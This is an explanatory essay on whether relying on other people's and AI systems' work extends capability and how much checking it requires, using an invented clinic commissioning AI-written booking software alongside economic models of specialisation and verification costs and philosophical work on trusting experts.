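# Whether relying on other people's and AI systems' work extends what people can do, and how far they must be able to check it

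## What it means to rely on work one did not do

Delegation means having someone or something else do a piece of work and then acting on the result. Most of what people achieve depends on it. A doctor prescribes drugs she could not synthesise, based on trials she did not run, and she reads about those trials on a computer whose workings she could not explain. Economists, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have studied whether relying on others extends what people can do, and what kind of checking, if any, such reliance requires. The same questions now arise about AI systems, which produce programs, proofs, research and plans.

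### A clinic that needs software

A clinic with three doctors and a receptionist might need software that lets patients book, move and cancel appointments and sends them a reminder the day before. If nobody there can program, the clinic can buy a finished program, hire a programmer, or describe what it wants to an AI system and use the code it produces.

The clinic is invented, but real practices take all of these routes. Small practices have typically used their record-keeping software without customizing it, according to TechTarget's *How no-code tools are democratizing EMR customization*, and some can now add functions such as automatic reminders by typing a request in plain language to an AI tool. This description of the tool comes from the chief executive of the company that makes it. A Michigan orthopaedic practice looked for a vendor to help with patient communication, found that the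 technology largely did not exist, and turned to a developer, as Lewis (2026) reports in *This Michigan orthopedic surgeon couldn't find the patient-communication tool he needed*. The general practitioner in Pursuit's *I’m a GP who’s built 10 apps* made most of those apps in two or three days each by prompting an AI agent. One of the apps helps patients draw up a checklist before a visit.

Suppose the clinic asks an AI system to write the program, and the program works. Whether the clinic can now do something it could not do before is a separate question from whether it had good reason to use the program with patients. A clinic can gain a great deal from software it had no good reason to rely on, as long as the software happens to keep working. It can also check every function of a program and gain nothing, if the paper diary did the job just as well.

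### Ability with and without help

Capability means what a person or group can reliably bring about with stated resources, so one good week of bookings is not enough to establish it. The resources need stating because someone's unaided ability (what they can do without the delegate's help) can differ greatly from their assisted ability (what they can do with it).

In *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, Wang, Beaudry and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to the clinic's. Their hospital department had an obsolete program for tracking the radioactive seeds that doctors implant in tumours. A physicist with no experience of web development replaced it in roughly 13 hours by typing about 115 requests to Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, which wrote all of the code. The new program had all eight functions that the department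 had listed in advance, including four that the old one lacked, such as a log of every change. Five colleagues who used both programs gave the new one a median usability score of 95 out of 100, compared with 32.5 for the old one.

The department can clearly do more with Claude Code than it could before, but nothing suggests that the physicist can do more without it. The study could not compare building the program with Claude Code to building it by hand, because the physicist lacked the skills to build it by hand. Colleagues with minimal coding experience later made four small changes in under ten minutes each, but they also used Claude Code. Without the tool, the department would presumably have a program that nobody there could repair. Wang and colleagues warn that maintenance depends on "continued affordable access to a capable coding assistant". In their case this meant a subscription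 at 20 dollars a month, so any account of what the department can now do should include that subscription.

### Delegation, verification and warranted reliance

Delegation has narrower senses than the one given above. In contract law, it means the transfer of contractual duties from one party to another (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, holds that delegating also requires assigning responsibility and authority. The wide sense covers all of the clinic's options, even buying a finished program from a company that has never heard of the clinic, because in each case the clinic acts on work it did not do. The product is whatever the delegate hands over, such as an object, a program, a proof, a piece of advice or a plan. The wide sense leaves open who answers for the result. A contract can move some duties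 to a supplier, but the clinic will still have to deal with the patients who arrive at the wrong hour.

Verifying a piece of work means testing whether it has the property one needs, with a test that the work would probably fail if it lacked that property. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a maze. An AI system reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person given only that answer must solve the maze to check it. If the system also highlights the path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

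The most important part of this definition is that the test would probably fail if the work were faulty. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new software will give two patients the same slot when both press the button in the same second. The receptionist books one appointment, and it appears in the calendar. It would have appeared with or without the fault, so the chance is still 20 per cent. Then two people test the software by pressing the button together. This test would expose the fault nine times in ten, and sound software would always pass it. If the software passes, the chance of a hidden fault falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4 per cent. The numbers are made up, but the two tests do differ in how much they reveal, and someone who only watches the software work will not notice the difference.

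Relying on work one did not do means acting on it. Reliance differs from trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A receptionist may distrust the new scheduling software but use it anyway because the clinic no longer keeps a paper diary. Reliance is warranted when a person has good enough reason to rely on the work, whether or not the work turns out to be good.

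Researchers who study AI advice often apply another standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts the definition that people rely appropriately if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Fok and Weld think the term "appropriate reliance" has become overloaded, so they split it into two. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice a person followed was correct, and strategy-graded reliance depends on whether following it was sensible given what the person could know. Warranted reliance is close to the strategy-graded notion. A clinic that chooses a program because hundreds of other practices have used it without trouble has good reason to rely on it, even if it crashes on the first morning, whereas a clinic that chooses a program by its logo lacks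 good reason even if the program runs for ten years.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter test, under which trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. This rules out trusting a system because of its logo. It also seems to rule out the trust of a careful buyer deceived by a clever fraud, which is harsh, since good reasons sometimes mislead. The looser standard is more useful for deciding what a clinic must be able to check.

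Relying on work one did not do takes better reasons when a failure would do more harm or could not be undone. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should determine how tightly the delegator controls it. The clinic can make its decision more reversible by keeping the paper diary alongside the software for a month, but it could not undo a leak of its patient list. *The VIBE-HI framework* (Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, 2026) proposes rules for software that clinicians build by prompting an AI system without reading the code. Under these rules, the riskiest feature of a project sets the level of control for the whole project, and any involvement of patient data requires formal testing and a software engineer as a partner. Appointment records would presumably count as patient data, so the clinic, which asked an AI system because it could not afford a programmer,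 would still need one. The proposal is based on a reading of the literature and four worked examples, and nobody has yet tested whether it prevents harm.

### Judging the output and judging the process

A clinic whose staff cannot read code can still have reasons to rely on a program. Joe Carlsmith sorts such reasons into two kinds in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay about whether AI systems could safely take over research on AI safety. Output-focused checking means judging the product itself by reading, testing, measuring or proving. Process-focused checking means judging who or what made the product, by track record, method, incentives and supervision. In his example, professors write a textbook on string theory, and someone wants to know whether it is broadly accurate and up to date. That person can read the book and try to understand its claims, or look into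 the professors' reputation and the peer review the book went through. Someone who knows no physics can only do the process-focused kind of checking.

As Carlsmith says, most real checking combines judging the output with judging whoever produced it. In his examples, the first depends on the second. A detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but those features count as evidence only because the detective thinks Bob could not invent a story that good. If a superintelligence told the same story, its detail would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, an employer's review of an employee's code may be good enough to catch innocent mistakes and still miss a bug that the employee meant to hide, so the review suffices only if the employer also has grounds to think that the employee is not hiding any.

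Process-focused checking depends on someone having judged outputs, because a track record is a list of earlier products that somebody found good or bad. Carlsmith therefore treats this kind of checking as a problem of generalisation. The checker has seen how the maker performs on work that is easy to judge, and wants to know how it will perform on work that is hard to judge.

The clinic's three options differ mainly in the evidence they offer about process. A finished program comes with other customers, perhaps a certificate, and a company with a reputation to lose. A programmer comes with references. A program that an AI system wrote this morning has no other users, and what people know about the system may not apply to its next version; Wang and colleagues caution that the same prompts given to a different model might yield different results. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi describe a related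 change. Programmers have always depended on compilers and libraries that they never read, but these were peripheral to their work, and they could explain the code they wrote themselves. When someone ships AI-written code without looking at it, the main part of the work goes unread. The clinic reads no code from anyone, so it could not see this difference. But it can no longer assume that somebody understood the program, a reason for relying on it that the clinic may never have noticed it had.

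### Four things to verify

A user who asks "Does it work?" might want to check at least four things: that the product meets the stated request, that the request was the right one, that nothing harmful came with the product, and that the maker is reliable.

Of these, a layman can most easily test whether the product meets the request. The physicist in the hospital study tried each new feature by hand, as a clinical user would, and sent back whatever failed. This testing covers only the situations someone thinks to try. Wang and colleagues had no automated tests and no outside engineer to review the code, and they say that its lasting correctness and security have not been established.

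A product can meet the request exactly and still be wrong. Suppose the clinic asks for software that offers patients every free quarter of an hour, but forgets to mention that a first visit takes half an hour. The software would book first visits into slots that are too short, and the morning's schedule would break down. Comparing the program with the request would not reveal the mistake, because the mistake is in the request. Tomašev and colleagues trace such errors in human organisations to experienced people who assume that the less experienced know what they know, and they add that AI systems may be reluctant to challenge an instruction. The clinic, however, can judge this kind of mistake better than any programmer. Before Claude Code wrote anything, the physicist had it set out a plan in ordinary language and corrected the plan for clinical sense, which required knowledge of the clinic's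 work but not of programming.

Harmful extras are harder to find, since the user does not know what to look for. The Israeli security firm Red Access reported about 380,000 publicly accessible items built with AI coding and hosting tools, some 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). One was a hospital's application with summaries of doctor-patient conversations, complaints and staff schedules. Axios confirmed several exposed applications itself but does not list the hospital's among them. The researchers said some of the tools made an application public unless its owner changed a setting. The companies dispute the framing. Replit's chief executive replied that anyone can open a public app by design and that one click makes it private, and Base44 complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed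 to investigate. Either way, a receptionist who tests the software by booking appointments would not discover that strangers can read the list, and the clinic might use the program for years without finding out. The program is in this way similar to what economists call a credence good, a product whose buyers cannot tell, even after using it, how good it is or whether they needed it.

The maker's reliability matters most for whatever the other checks don't cover and for later changes to the software. It will need repairs, and the clinic will go back to the same company, programmer or AI system for them. Even a perfect test of today's version would not show whether next month's correction will break something else.

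### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. An argument or a mathematical proof can establish what follows from its premises, but not whether those premises hold in a clinic. An experiment can show that help caused a difference for the people, tasks and tools it studied. It can also correct people's beliefs about their own performance. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a trial in which sixteen experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, while the measurements showed them 19 per cent slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result may not apply to later ones. Records of use cover far more people under ordinary conditions, but they rarely show what would have happened without the help, and the people who compile them may have a commercial interest in the results. A single case, such as the seed inventory, proves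 that something can happen and may show how, but not how often.

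## Economic theory of what dividing work adds, and whose ability it becomes

A clinic that buys or commissions its booking software divides work with someone else. Since the eighteenth century, economists have had a theory that explains well why people produce more when they divide work. Its classic versions mostly assume that the work people get from one another is sound. Some of the theory's conclusions change when it includes the effort of checking that work.

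### Producing more with the same people

Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* (1776) begins with pin-making. Smith thinks a man untrained in the trade and unfamiliar with its machinery could scarcely make one pin in a day, and certainly not twenty. In a workshop, one person draws out the wire, another straightens it, another cuts it, and so on. According to the first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor*, ten people working this way could make upwards of 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, which is more than 240 times what any of them could have made alone.

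The factor of 240 probably overstates what the division of labour adds. Smith's lone worker lacks training and machine skills as well as colleagues, so the comparison combines the effects of all three. A trained pin-maker who did every step himself with the same machines would presumably have made far more than twenty pins a day.

Still, there is good reason to expect a gain from dividing work, because time spent on a task usually yields more for workers who concentrate on a narrow range of skills (Becker and Murphy 1992, *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*). A surgeon operates better than a doctor who operates only occasionally, because she gets more practice and has more reason to study surgery. In Becker and Murphy's model, all workers start out identical and become different by specialising.

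Dividing work can also save labour when one party is better at everything. In *On Foreign Trade* (1817), David Ricardo supposes that England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes both, together they use 390 man-years. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, they get the same goods for 360. Swapping cloth for wine saves England 20 man-years and Portugal 10, although Portugal could have made the cloth with less labour than England.

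In a footnote, Ricardo describes two men who both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by 20 per cent for hats and by a third for shoes. If the slower man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a month, the faster man can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. If each spends one month on hats and one on shoes, together they make 33 hats and 35 pairs of shoes. If instead the slower man makes only hats for both months, while the faster man spends nine-tenths of his time on shoes and the rest on hats, they make 33.6 hats and 36 pairs of shoes, more of both in the same hours. The faster man gives up 0.9 of a hat for each pair of shoes he makes, while the slower man gives up a whole hat, so the faster man should make most of the shoes.

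By the same reasoning, a doctor who programs better than anyone she could hire may still do best to see patients and let someone else write the software. But the reasoning assumes that one hat is as good as another, so neither man spends time checking the quality of the other's work.

### Using knowledge one does not have

Smith's workers could presumably have learned one another's operations, and Ricardo's faster man can make his own hats. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) instead deals with knowledge that nobody could collect in one place, such as which machines stand idle this week or who has surplus stock. In its best-known example, either someone finds a new use for tin or a source of tin is lost. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin, switch to substitutes, or use less of the substitutes as those get scarcer too. Almost none of them know which event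 raised the price, and they do not need to.

Hayek thinks that much of civilisation works by people using formulas, symbols and rules that they do not understand, which lets them draw on "knowledge which individually we do not possess". If he is right, people can gain from other people's knowledge without understanding it, and requiring them to understand everything they use would deprive them of most of what they have.

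This does little to help the clinic with its software, though. A price summarises how scarce something is, but it does not show whether the metal in the crate is tin. Hayek can leave that problem out because a buyer can have a sample of the metal tested, whereas the clinic has no comparable test for a program. He touches on the problem when he grants that a body of well-chosen experts may command the best scientific knowledge, but adds that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. He also says that people built their present practices on habits and institutions that had already proved successful. Because this is an appeal to track record, even Hayek's case for relying on what one does not understand includes some process-focused checking, spread over generations.

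Hayek's argument also helps to explain why delegating takes effort even when the delegate works for free. The clinic's staff know that first visits take half an hour, but a programmer or an AI system has to be told. Hayek thought that knowledge of local circumstances could not reach a central planner as statistics, and some of it may be nearly as hard to put into a request for software.

### What limits the division of work

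If specialising always raised output, everyone in a market would do best to join one enormous team in which each person did one tiny task. Smith thought that the size of the market set the limit. Becker and Murphy think that the cost of coordinating specialists usually sets it sooner. They write the trade-off as

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

where y is the net output per member of a team, n is the number of members and H is the general knowledge available to them. B is the benefit of specialising, which rises with both n and H. C is each member's share of the cost of coordination, which also rises with n. The best team size is the one at which a further member would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

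As a made-up example, suppose B is 10√n and C is n. Someone working alone nets 9, while the best team has 25 members, who net 25 each. If coordination gets harder and C rises to 2.5n, the best team shrinks to 4 members, who net 10 each. If C stays at n and better knowledge doubles B to 20√n, the best team grows to 100 members.

Becker and Murphy's coordination costs include shirking, breakdowns, misleading information, and "hold-up", in which one member exploits the fact that the others cannot finish without him. Trust, enforceable contracts and stable laws reduce these costs. Checking is a coordination cost too, since people check one another's work largely to catch shirking and misleading information. So when checking is expensive, people should specialise less.

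In one of their examples, most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. This is because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child, and would have to see several specialists to get adequate care. A clinic that cannot tell whether its trouble lies in the program, the server or its own instructions has the same reason to prefer a supplier who handles all three.

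Becker and Murphy support their view with examples rather than measurements of coordination costs. They point out that any big city has many copy editors with nearly the same skills, which would be odd if only the size of the market kept them from specialising further. They also ask why the pin factories of Smith's England did not merge and divide the work more finely. They concede that there may be other explanations, for instance that the copy editors' skills differ more than they seem to, or that each factory served its own local market.

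In the formula, growing knowledge makes larger teams worthwhile. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, gives a reason it may also make them unavoidable. People are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited speed. As knowledge accumulates, anyone who wants to add to it must study longer or master a smaller part of it, and those who specialize need colleagues who know the rest.

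Jones looked for this pattern in 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and inventors who worked alone became about 6 per cent less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. Teams were also larger in fields with more to learn, averaging 2.91 inventors on drug patents and 1.41 on patents for amusement devices. But people in nearly all fields made their first invention at about 29, so inventors in the more demanding fields seem to cope by specialising rather than by studying longer.

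Jones found birth dates for only about 56,000 inventors, who were not a random sample, and the people named on a patent may not be the ones who did the work. But team size rose in all 36 technical fields he examined, so a change of habit in a few industries could not explain the increase.

Jones's findings suggest that checking gets harder as each person's expertise narrows, because fewer colleagues can judge it, though he does not study checking directly. He quotes an account of the invention of the microprocessor in which Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor had an architecture but did not really know how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. Hoff and Mazor could still find out whether Faggin's chip ran, but they would presumably have struggled to find a mistake in his design by reading it.

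### Adding the cost of checking

How much checking is worth doing depends on how often the work is defective, how much harm an unnoticed defect does, and how good the check is. For example, suppose someone could do a job without mistakes in 10 hours, or spend 1 hour specifying it for a delegate. The delegate's work is defective one time in five, and an unnoticed defect wastes 30 hours. A 3-hour check finds 80 per cent of the defects, and each of those takes 2 hours to repair.

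Delegating without a check costs 1 + (0.2 × 30) = 7 hours on average. Delegating with a check costs 1 + 3 + (0.2 × 0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 30) = 5.52 hours. The picture changes if an unnoticed defect costs 200 hours:

| Expected cost in hours | Defect costs 30 hours | Defect costs 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job oneself | 10 | 10 |
| Delegate without checking | 7 | 41 |
| Delegate and check | 5.52 | 12.32 |

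With these figures, the check is worth its 3 hours if the loss from an unnoticed defect exceeds 20.75 hours. Delegating with a check is better than doing the job oneself until that loss reaches 142 hours. Above that, the few defects the check misses do so much damage that a competent person should do the work alone.

The 10-hour figure assumes that the person never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic. If their own work had a 2 per cent chance of containing the same 200-hour defect, doing the job would take 14 hours on average, and delegating with a check would again be quicker. Delegating would also be quicker if the 3-hour check found 95 per cent of defects, since it would then take 6.38 hours instead of 12.32.

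These are averages over many jobs. A firm with a hundred programs can absorb an occasional 200-hour loss, but a clinic with one program might not recover from it. The calculation also depends on how often products are defective. A clinic that never checks and can't draw on anyone else's experience learns that rate only from its losses.

Someone who cannot do the job at all, like the clinic, has to compare delegating with going without the product, rather than with spending 10 hours making it. Suppose the software would save the clinic's staff 50 hours of work. If a defect would lose them 200 hours, delegating with a check still leaves the clinic 37.68 hours better off on average, and delegating without one leaves it 9 hours better off. A faultless programmer would instead write the program in 10 hours. The clinic therefore has good reason to accept risks that someone more competent should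 refuse.

People who cannot do a job are often worse at checking it too. The clinic's 3-hour check might find only 30 per cent of defects instead of 80. If a defect would lose the clinic 30 hours, delegating with this weaker check takes an expected 8.32 hours, compared with 7 hours without a check. If a defect would lose it 200 hours, the same check reduces the expected total from 41 hours to 32.12. A weak check can therefore be well worth making when the possible loss is large, even if it would waste time on smaller risks. In the 200-hour case, the clinic would also gain by paying an outside engineer anything less than the equivalent of 19.8 hours to bring the check back to 80 per cent.

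### When making gets cheaper and checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this cost. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI systems that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks.) They assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. They also assume that the cost of verifying the result stays bounded by human limits, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long mistakes take to show. The range of tasks that AI systems can carry out then outgrows the range that people can afford to verify, and they call the difference the measurability gap.

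Work falls into four kinds, depending on what it costs to automate and to verify. AI systems can safely take over tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify. People go on doing tasks that are costly to automate but affordable to verify. A third kind is too costly to automate or verify. Tasks that AI systems do cheaply but people cannot afford to verify are the dangerous kind. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will hand these over anyway, because using unverified work becomes rational for each firm.

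Reducing the hours that production takes does not have this effect by itself. In the worked example, a check saves the same number of hours whether specifying the job takes an hour or a minute. The prediction needs a further condition, such as a shortage of reviewers. A firm with 30 hours of review time a week can check ten products of this kind. If AI systems let it make a hundred, it must release ninety unchecked or hold them back. When a defect loses the firm 30 hours, a firm that wants all hundred will release the ninety unchecked, since that uses 7 hours per product and doing the work itself uses 10.

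Even with plenty of reviewers, the prediction holds if the firm bears only part of the loss. Suppose a defect wastes 200 hours, 20 of the firm's and 180 of its customers'. The firm's expected total is 5 hours if it skips the check and 5.12 if it checks, so it skips the check. The expected total for the firm and its customers together then rises from 12.32 hours to 41. Catalini and colleagues call this unpriced harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, and they want liability rules that make whoever deployed the work bear the loss.

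Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, which AI systems are taking over. They cite research from 2025 that found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their argument, but it measures employment and does not yet show a shortage of people who can judge the work. Senior experts are also recording what they know, which helps to train the systems that may replace them.

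Catalini and colleagues think that using AI systems to check other AI systems' work creates false confidence, because the maker and the checker tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that two checks each find 80 per cent of defects. If their misses are independent, 4 per cent of defects escape both. If they miss the same defects, 20 per cent escape, and the second check finds nothing new. Catalini and colleagues put more hope in tools that turn an AI system's behaviour into signals an expert can take in quickly, in simulated practice for training new experts, and in systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can supervise them.

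All of this is theory, and much depends on the assumption about human limits, which other economists make differently. In a model by Pascual Restrepo, which Catalini and colleagues discuss, AI systems eventually take over every task that growth depends on, and output then grows with computing power. Catalini and colleagues reply that human verification will remain the bottleneck. But tests and formal proofs already let machines do some verification, and the tools for experts that they recommend would lower its cost further. So they must be claiming that the cost of verifying work falls more slowly than the cost of producing it. As evidence, they note that people first adopted AI systems for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Their theory predicts this, but people may also have started there because the systems were good at those tasks.

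The theory would be wrong if the time people spend checking each accepted piece of AI work fell about as fast as the cost of producing it, without more defects getting through. The prediction about firms would be wrong if firms routinely held back AI work when they were short of reviewers, even where customers would have borne most of the losses. The warning against using AI checkers would be much weaker if they missed quite different defects from the ones that AI makers introduce.

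The claim that unverified work does hidden damage is harder to test. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from MIT's business school, Catalini compares the damage to a debt that will come due at some point. He mentions the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. The crash shows that such failures happen, but it gives little evidence about whether they are building up now. A year without disasters could mean that the unchecked work was fine or that the damage has not shown up yet. To find out which, someone would have to take a random sample of the work already in use and audit it far more thoroughly than the firms did.

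### Whose ability it becomes

Smith's pin workshop can make 48,000 pins a day, though no member could do so alone. A worker who has only ever straightened wire may be unable to make a single pin. Smith complained, in a passage that Becker and Murphy quote, that people who spend their lives on a few simple operations generally become "stupid and ignorant". So a group can gain assisted ability while its members lose unaided ability. If the clinic's new software lets it handle twice as many bookings, the clinic may have become more capable, or it may only have gained access to someone else's capability.

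In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a notebook can do for one person what memory does for others. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he always has the notebook and regularly consults it, gets the information easily, and accepts it automatically. He also endorsed the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this endorsement is necessary.

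The clinic's appointment calendar meets most of these conditions. The receptionist looks at it all day, finds what she needs in seconds and trusts it. But patients enter many of the bookings themselves, so nobody at the clinic has endorsed them beforehand. The AI system that wrote the program meets the conditions much less well, because the clinic consults it perhaps a few times a year and should not accept new code automatically. On this view, the clinic has not acquired the ability to program, though it may have extended its memory.

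For Clark and Chalmers, a tool has a stronger claim to be part of a person's mind if the person automatically accepts the information it provides. A receptionist who checks the calendar against a second record every morning relies on it more sensibly than one who doesn't, but by this condition she has less claim to call it part of her mind. Their conditions concern how closely a person and a tool work together, not whether the person is justified in relying on the tool.

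*External Capabilities* (2008), by James Foster and Christopher Handy, better fits the clinic's dealings with a programmer. It describes capabilities that a person has through a relationship with someone else. For example, a woman who cannot read may still be able to find out what a letter says because her daughter reads it to her, for as long as her daughter is there and willing. Likewise, a clinic with a programmer on call can get its software changed without being able to change it, provided that the programmer is available. A subscription to an AI system is a commercial arrangement and hardly a relationship, but it has similar effects, as with the hospital's seed inventory program.

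Capability depends on the resources one states, so given a supplier, the clinic can have its software repaired. Whether to call this ability the clinic's own is partly a question about words. Someone might object that it was never the clinic's own if it disappears when the supplier leaves. Clark and Chalmers considered a similar worry about tools that people can lose. They replied that people also lose abilities they hold in their heads, for example when they sleep or get drunk, and that it is enough if an ability is generally there when needed. This seems right as far as it goes. If a power cut stops a surgeon from operating, we don't conclude that she never could.

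The objection does identify a practical difference between the clinic's options, which is what happens if the supplier disappears. If the clinic rents a finished program that runs on the vendor's computers, it may lose the program and the appointment records at once. If the clinic has the code, the program keeps running, whether a hired programmer or an AI system wrote it. Another programmer can take over from the first after some weeks of reading the code, and a competing AI system can probably repair a program that an AI system wrote. Losing one of several interchangeable suppliers does little harm. A supplier that the clinic cannot replace can do harm even if it stays, because it can raise its price, which is the hold-up problem on Becker and Murphy's list.

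It also matters what the clinic could do without a supplier. Ricardo thought that if Portugal lost its foreign trade, it would have to make its own cloth, and would probably get less of it and of poorer quality. The clinic could not make even bad software, so it would have to go back to the paper diary and would need a receptionist who remembers how to run one.

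## Philosophical arguments about relying on what one cannot check

Economic calculations about delegation take the rate of defects as given. A clinic whose staff cannot read code has to estimate that rate, and nearly all the evidence available to it comes from someone else. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe something on another person's word. AI systems add a difficulty, because there may be no one who understands how they reached a result.

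### Deferring to someone who knows more

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with things he believes without having the evidence for them, for example that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because there is too much evidence and much of it takes years of training to obtain.

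In Hardwig's argument, an expert has done the research needed to find out whether some claim is true. A layman has not, but he has good reason to think that the expert has. Hardwig concludes that the layman then has good reason to believe the claim too, even if he could never learn to do the research, cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is, and would not understand it if he saw it. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity, but he thinks it reasonable to believe the theory anyway.

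Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence oneself, mainly by considering what would follow if it were not. People in a complex society together know far more than any one of them could learn. If believing without having the evidence were irrational, most of everyone's beliefs would be irrational, and the problem would grow as the society learned more. A critic could accept this result but would still need to say why believing an oncologist is better than believing a horoscope, which is the difference Hardwig wants to explain.

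Hardwig then makes a stronger claim, that a layman is often more rational if he does not think for himself. Someone who judged everything for himself would have cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. The layman can raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good, so he may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to him. He can sensibly ask other experts about the first one, but he is then relying on more experts.

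Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer to an expert on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These grounds matter more to laymen than to the expert's peers, who can test his arguments whatever his motives. Hardwig thinks a layman who cannot rank disagreeing experts should suspend belief or admit that his choice between them has no rational basis.

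Hardwig's argument is doubtful where it denies that the layman's reasons are evidence for the claim itself. He reasons that the case for the claim gets no stronger when one more person hears about it, but the layman's own position does change. Suppose the clinic thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its program has a serious flaw, and asks an engineer who approves 95 per cent of sound programs and 20 per cent of flawed ones. If she approves it, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76), or 5 per cent, so asking her is an indirect test of the program. Hardwig grants that the point depends on what one means by evidence, and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that the layman's reasons depend on the expert's.

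That weaker claim implies that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the clinic buys a finished program, there is presumably such a person at the company, but there may not be one if an AI system wrote the program this morning and nobody has read it.

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. According to William Bugg, one of them, building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig thinks that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. Someone deciding whether to use the result does not have to settle which is true.

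### Seeing for oneself and taking people at their word

John Locke would have rejected the first description. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he compared knowing through other people's understanding to seeing through their eyes, and held that borrowed opinions add nothing to what one knows, even when true. As a rule for what to believe, this leads to the result that Hardwig finds absurd. Locke's view is more convincing as an account of understanding, since a patient can repeat a correct diagnosis without understanding it.

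Few philosophers now go as far as Locke, but they disagree about what a listener needs before believing a speaker. Elizabeth Fricker holds that the listener needs some independent grounds for thinking the speaker sincere and competent, and should watch for signs that the speaker is not. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. C. A. J. Coady argues that people have checked very little testimony against their own observations, and that most of what they would use to check it is also testimony, which suggests that Fricker's side asks too much.

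The dispute makes little difference to the clinic, because both sides would tell it to look for evidence about the people advising it. Burge permits believing people by default, but that permission is weak for a salesman who earns a commission on the booking software, since the commission is a reason for doubt. It is harder to say whether someone who cannot program can make good use of such evidence.

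### Choosing between experts

In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig described the layman's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replied in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a novice can draw on five kinds of evidence: how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what qualified judges think of each expert, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before. Levy objects in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) that a novice would already need expertise to use this evidence well.

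Suppose two programmers have looked at the clinic's new AI-written program. Maria says it is safe to use, but Paul says it will expose patient records and needs rewriting.

The receptionist could listen to them argue and notice who can answer the other's objections. Levy thinks this mostly measures skill in debate, since a well-prepared speaker will beat a real expert who debates badly. If Paul has a reply to everything, it may only be because he has had this argument before.

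The clinic could also ask other programmers. If a second engineer is as good as the one in the earlier calculation and reaches her verdict independently, her approval lowers the chance of a flaw from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If she merely repeats what the first engineer said, the chance stays at 5 per cent. Goldman recognised that agreement counts only to the extent that it is independent. Levy argues that outsiders can't tell how independent it is or ought to be, since good scientists constantly and properly rely on one another. Three programmers might all approve the program because it uses a popular login system that none of them has examined, and the receptionist can't tell whether relying on that system is sensible or careless.

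Credentials are easier to look up, but the clinic then needs to know which certificates are good evidence of expertise, which raises the same problem again. Levy adds that in long public disputes, both sides can usually produce people with excellent credentials. For example, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped those who spread doubt about climate science.

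Even people's interests, which seem the simplest thing to judge, can be hard for a novice to weigh. Paul would earn money from rewriting the program, but Maria recommended it and would look foolish if it leaked. Levy thinks that novices often face this situation, where everyone has something at stake and it takes inside knowledge to tell whose interests have distorted their judgement more.

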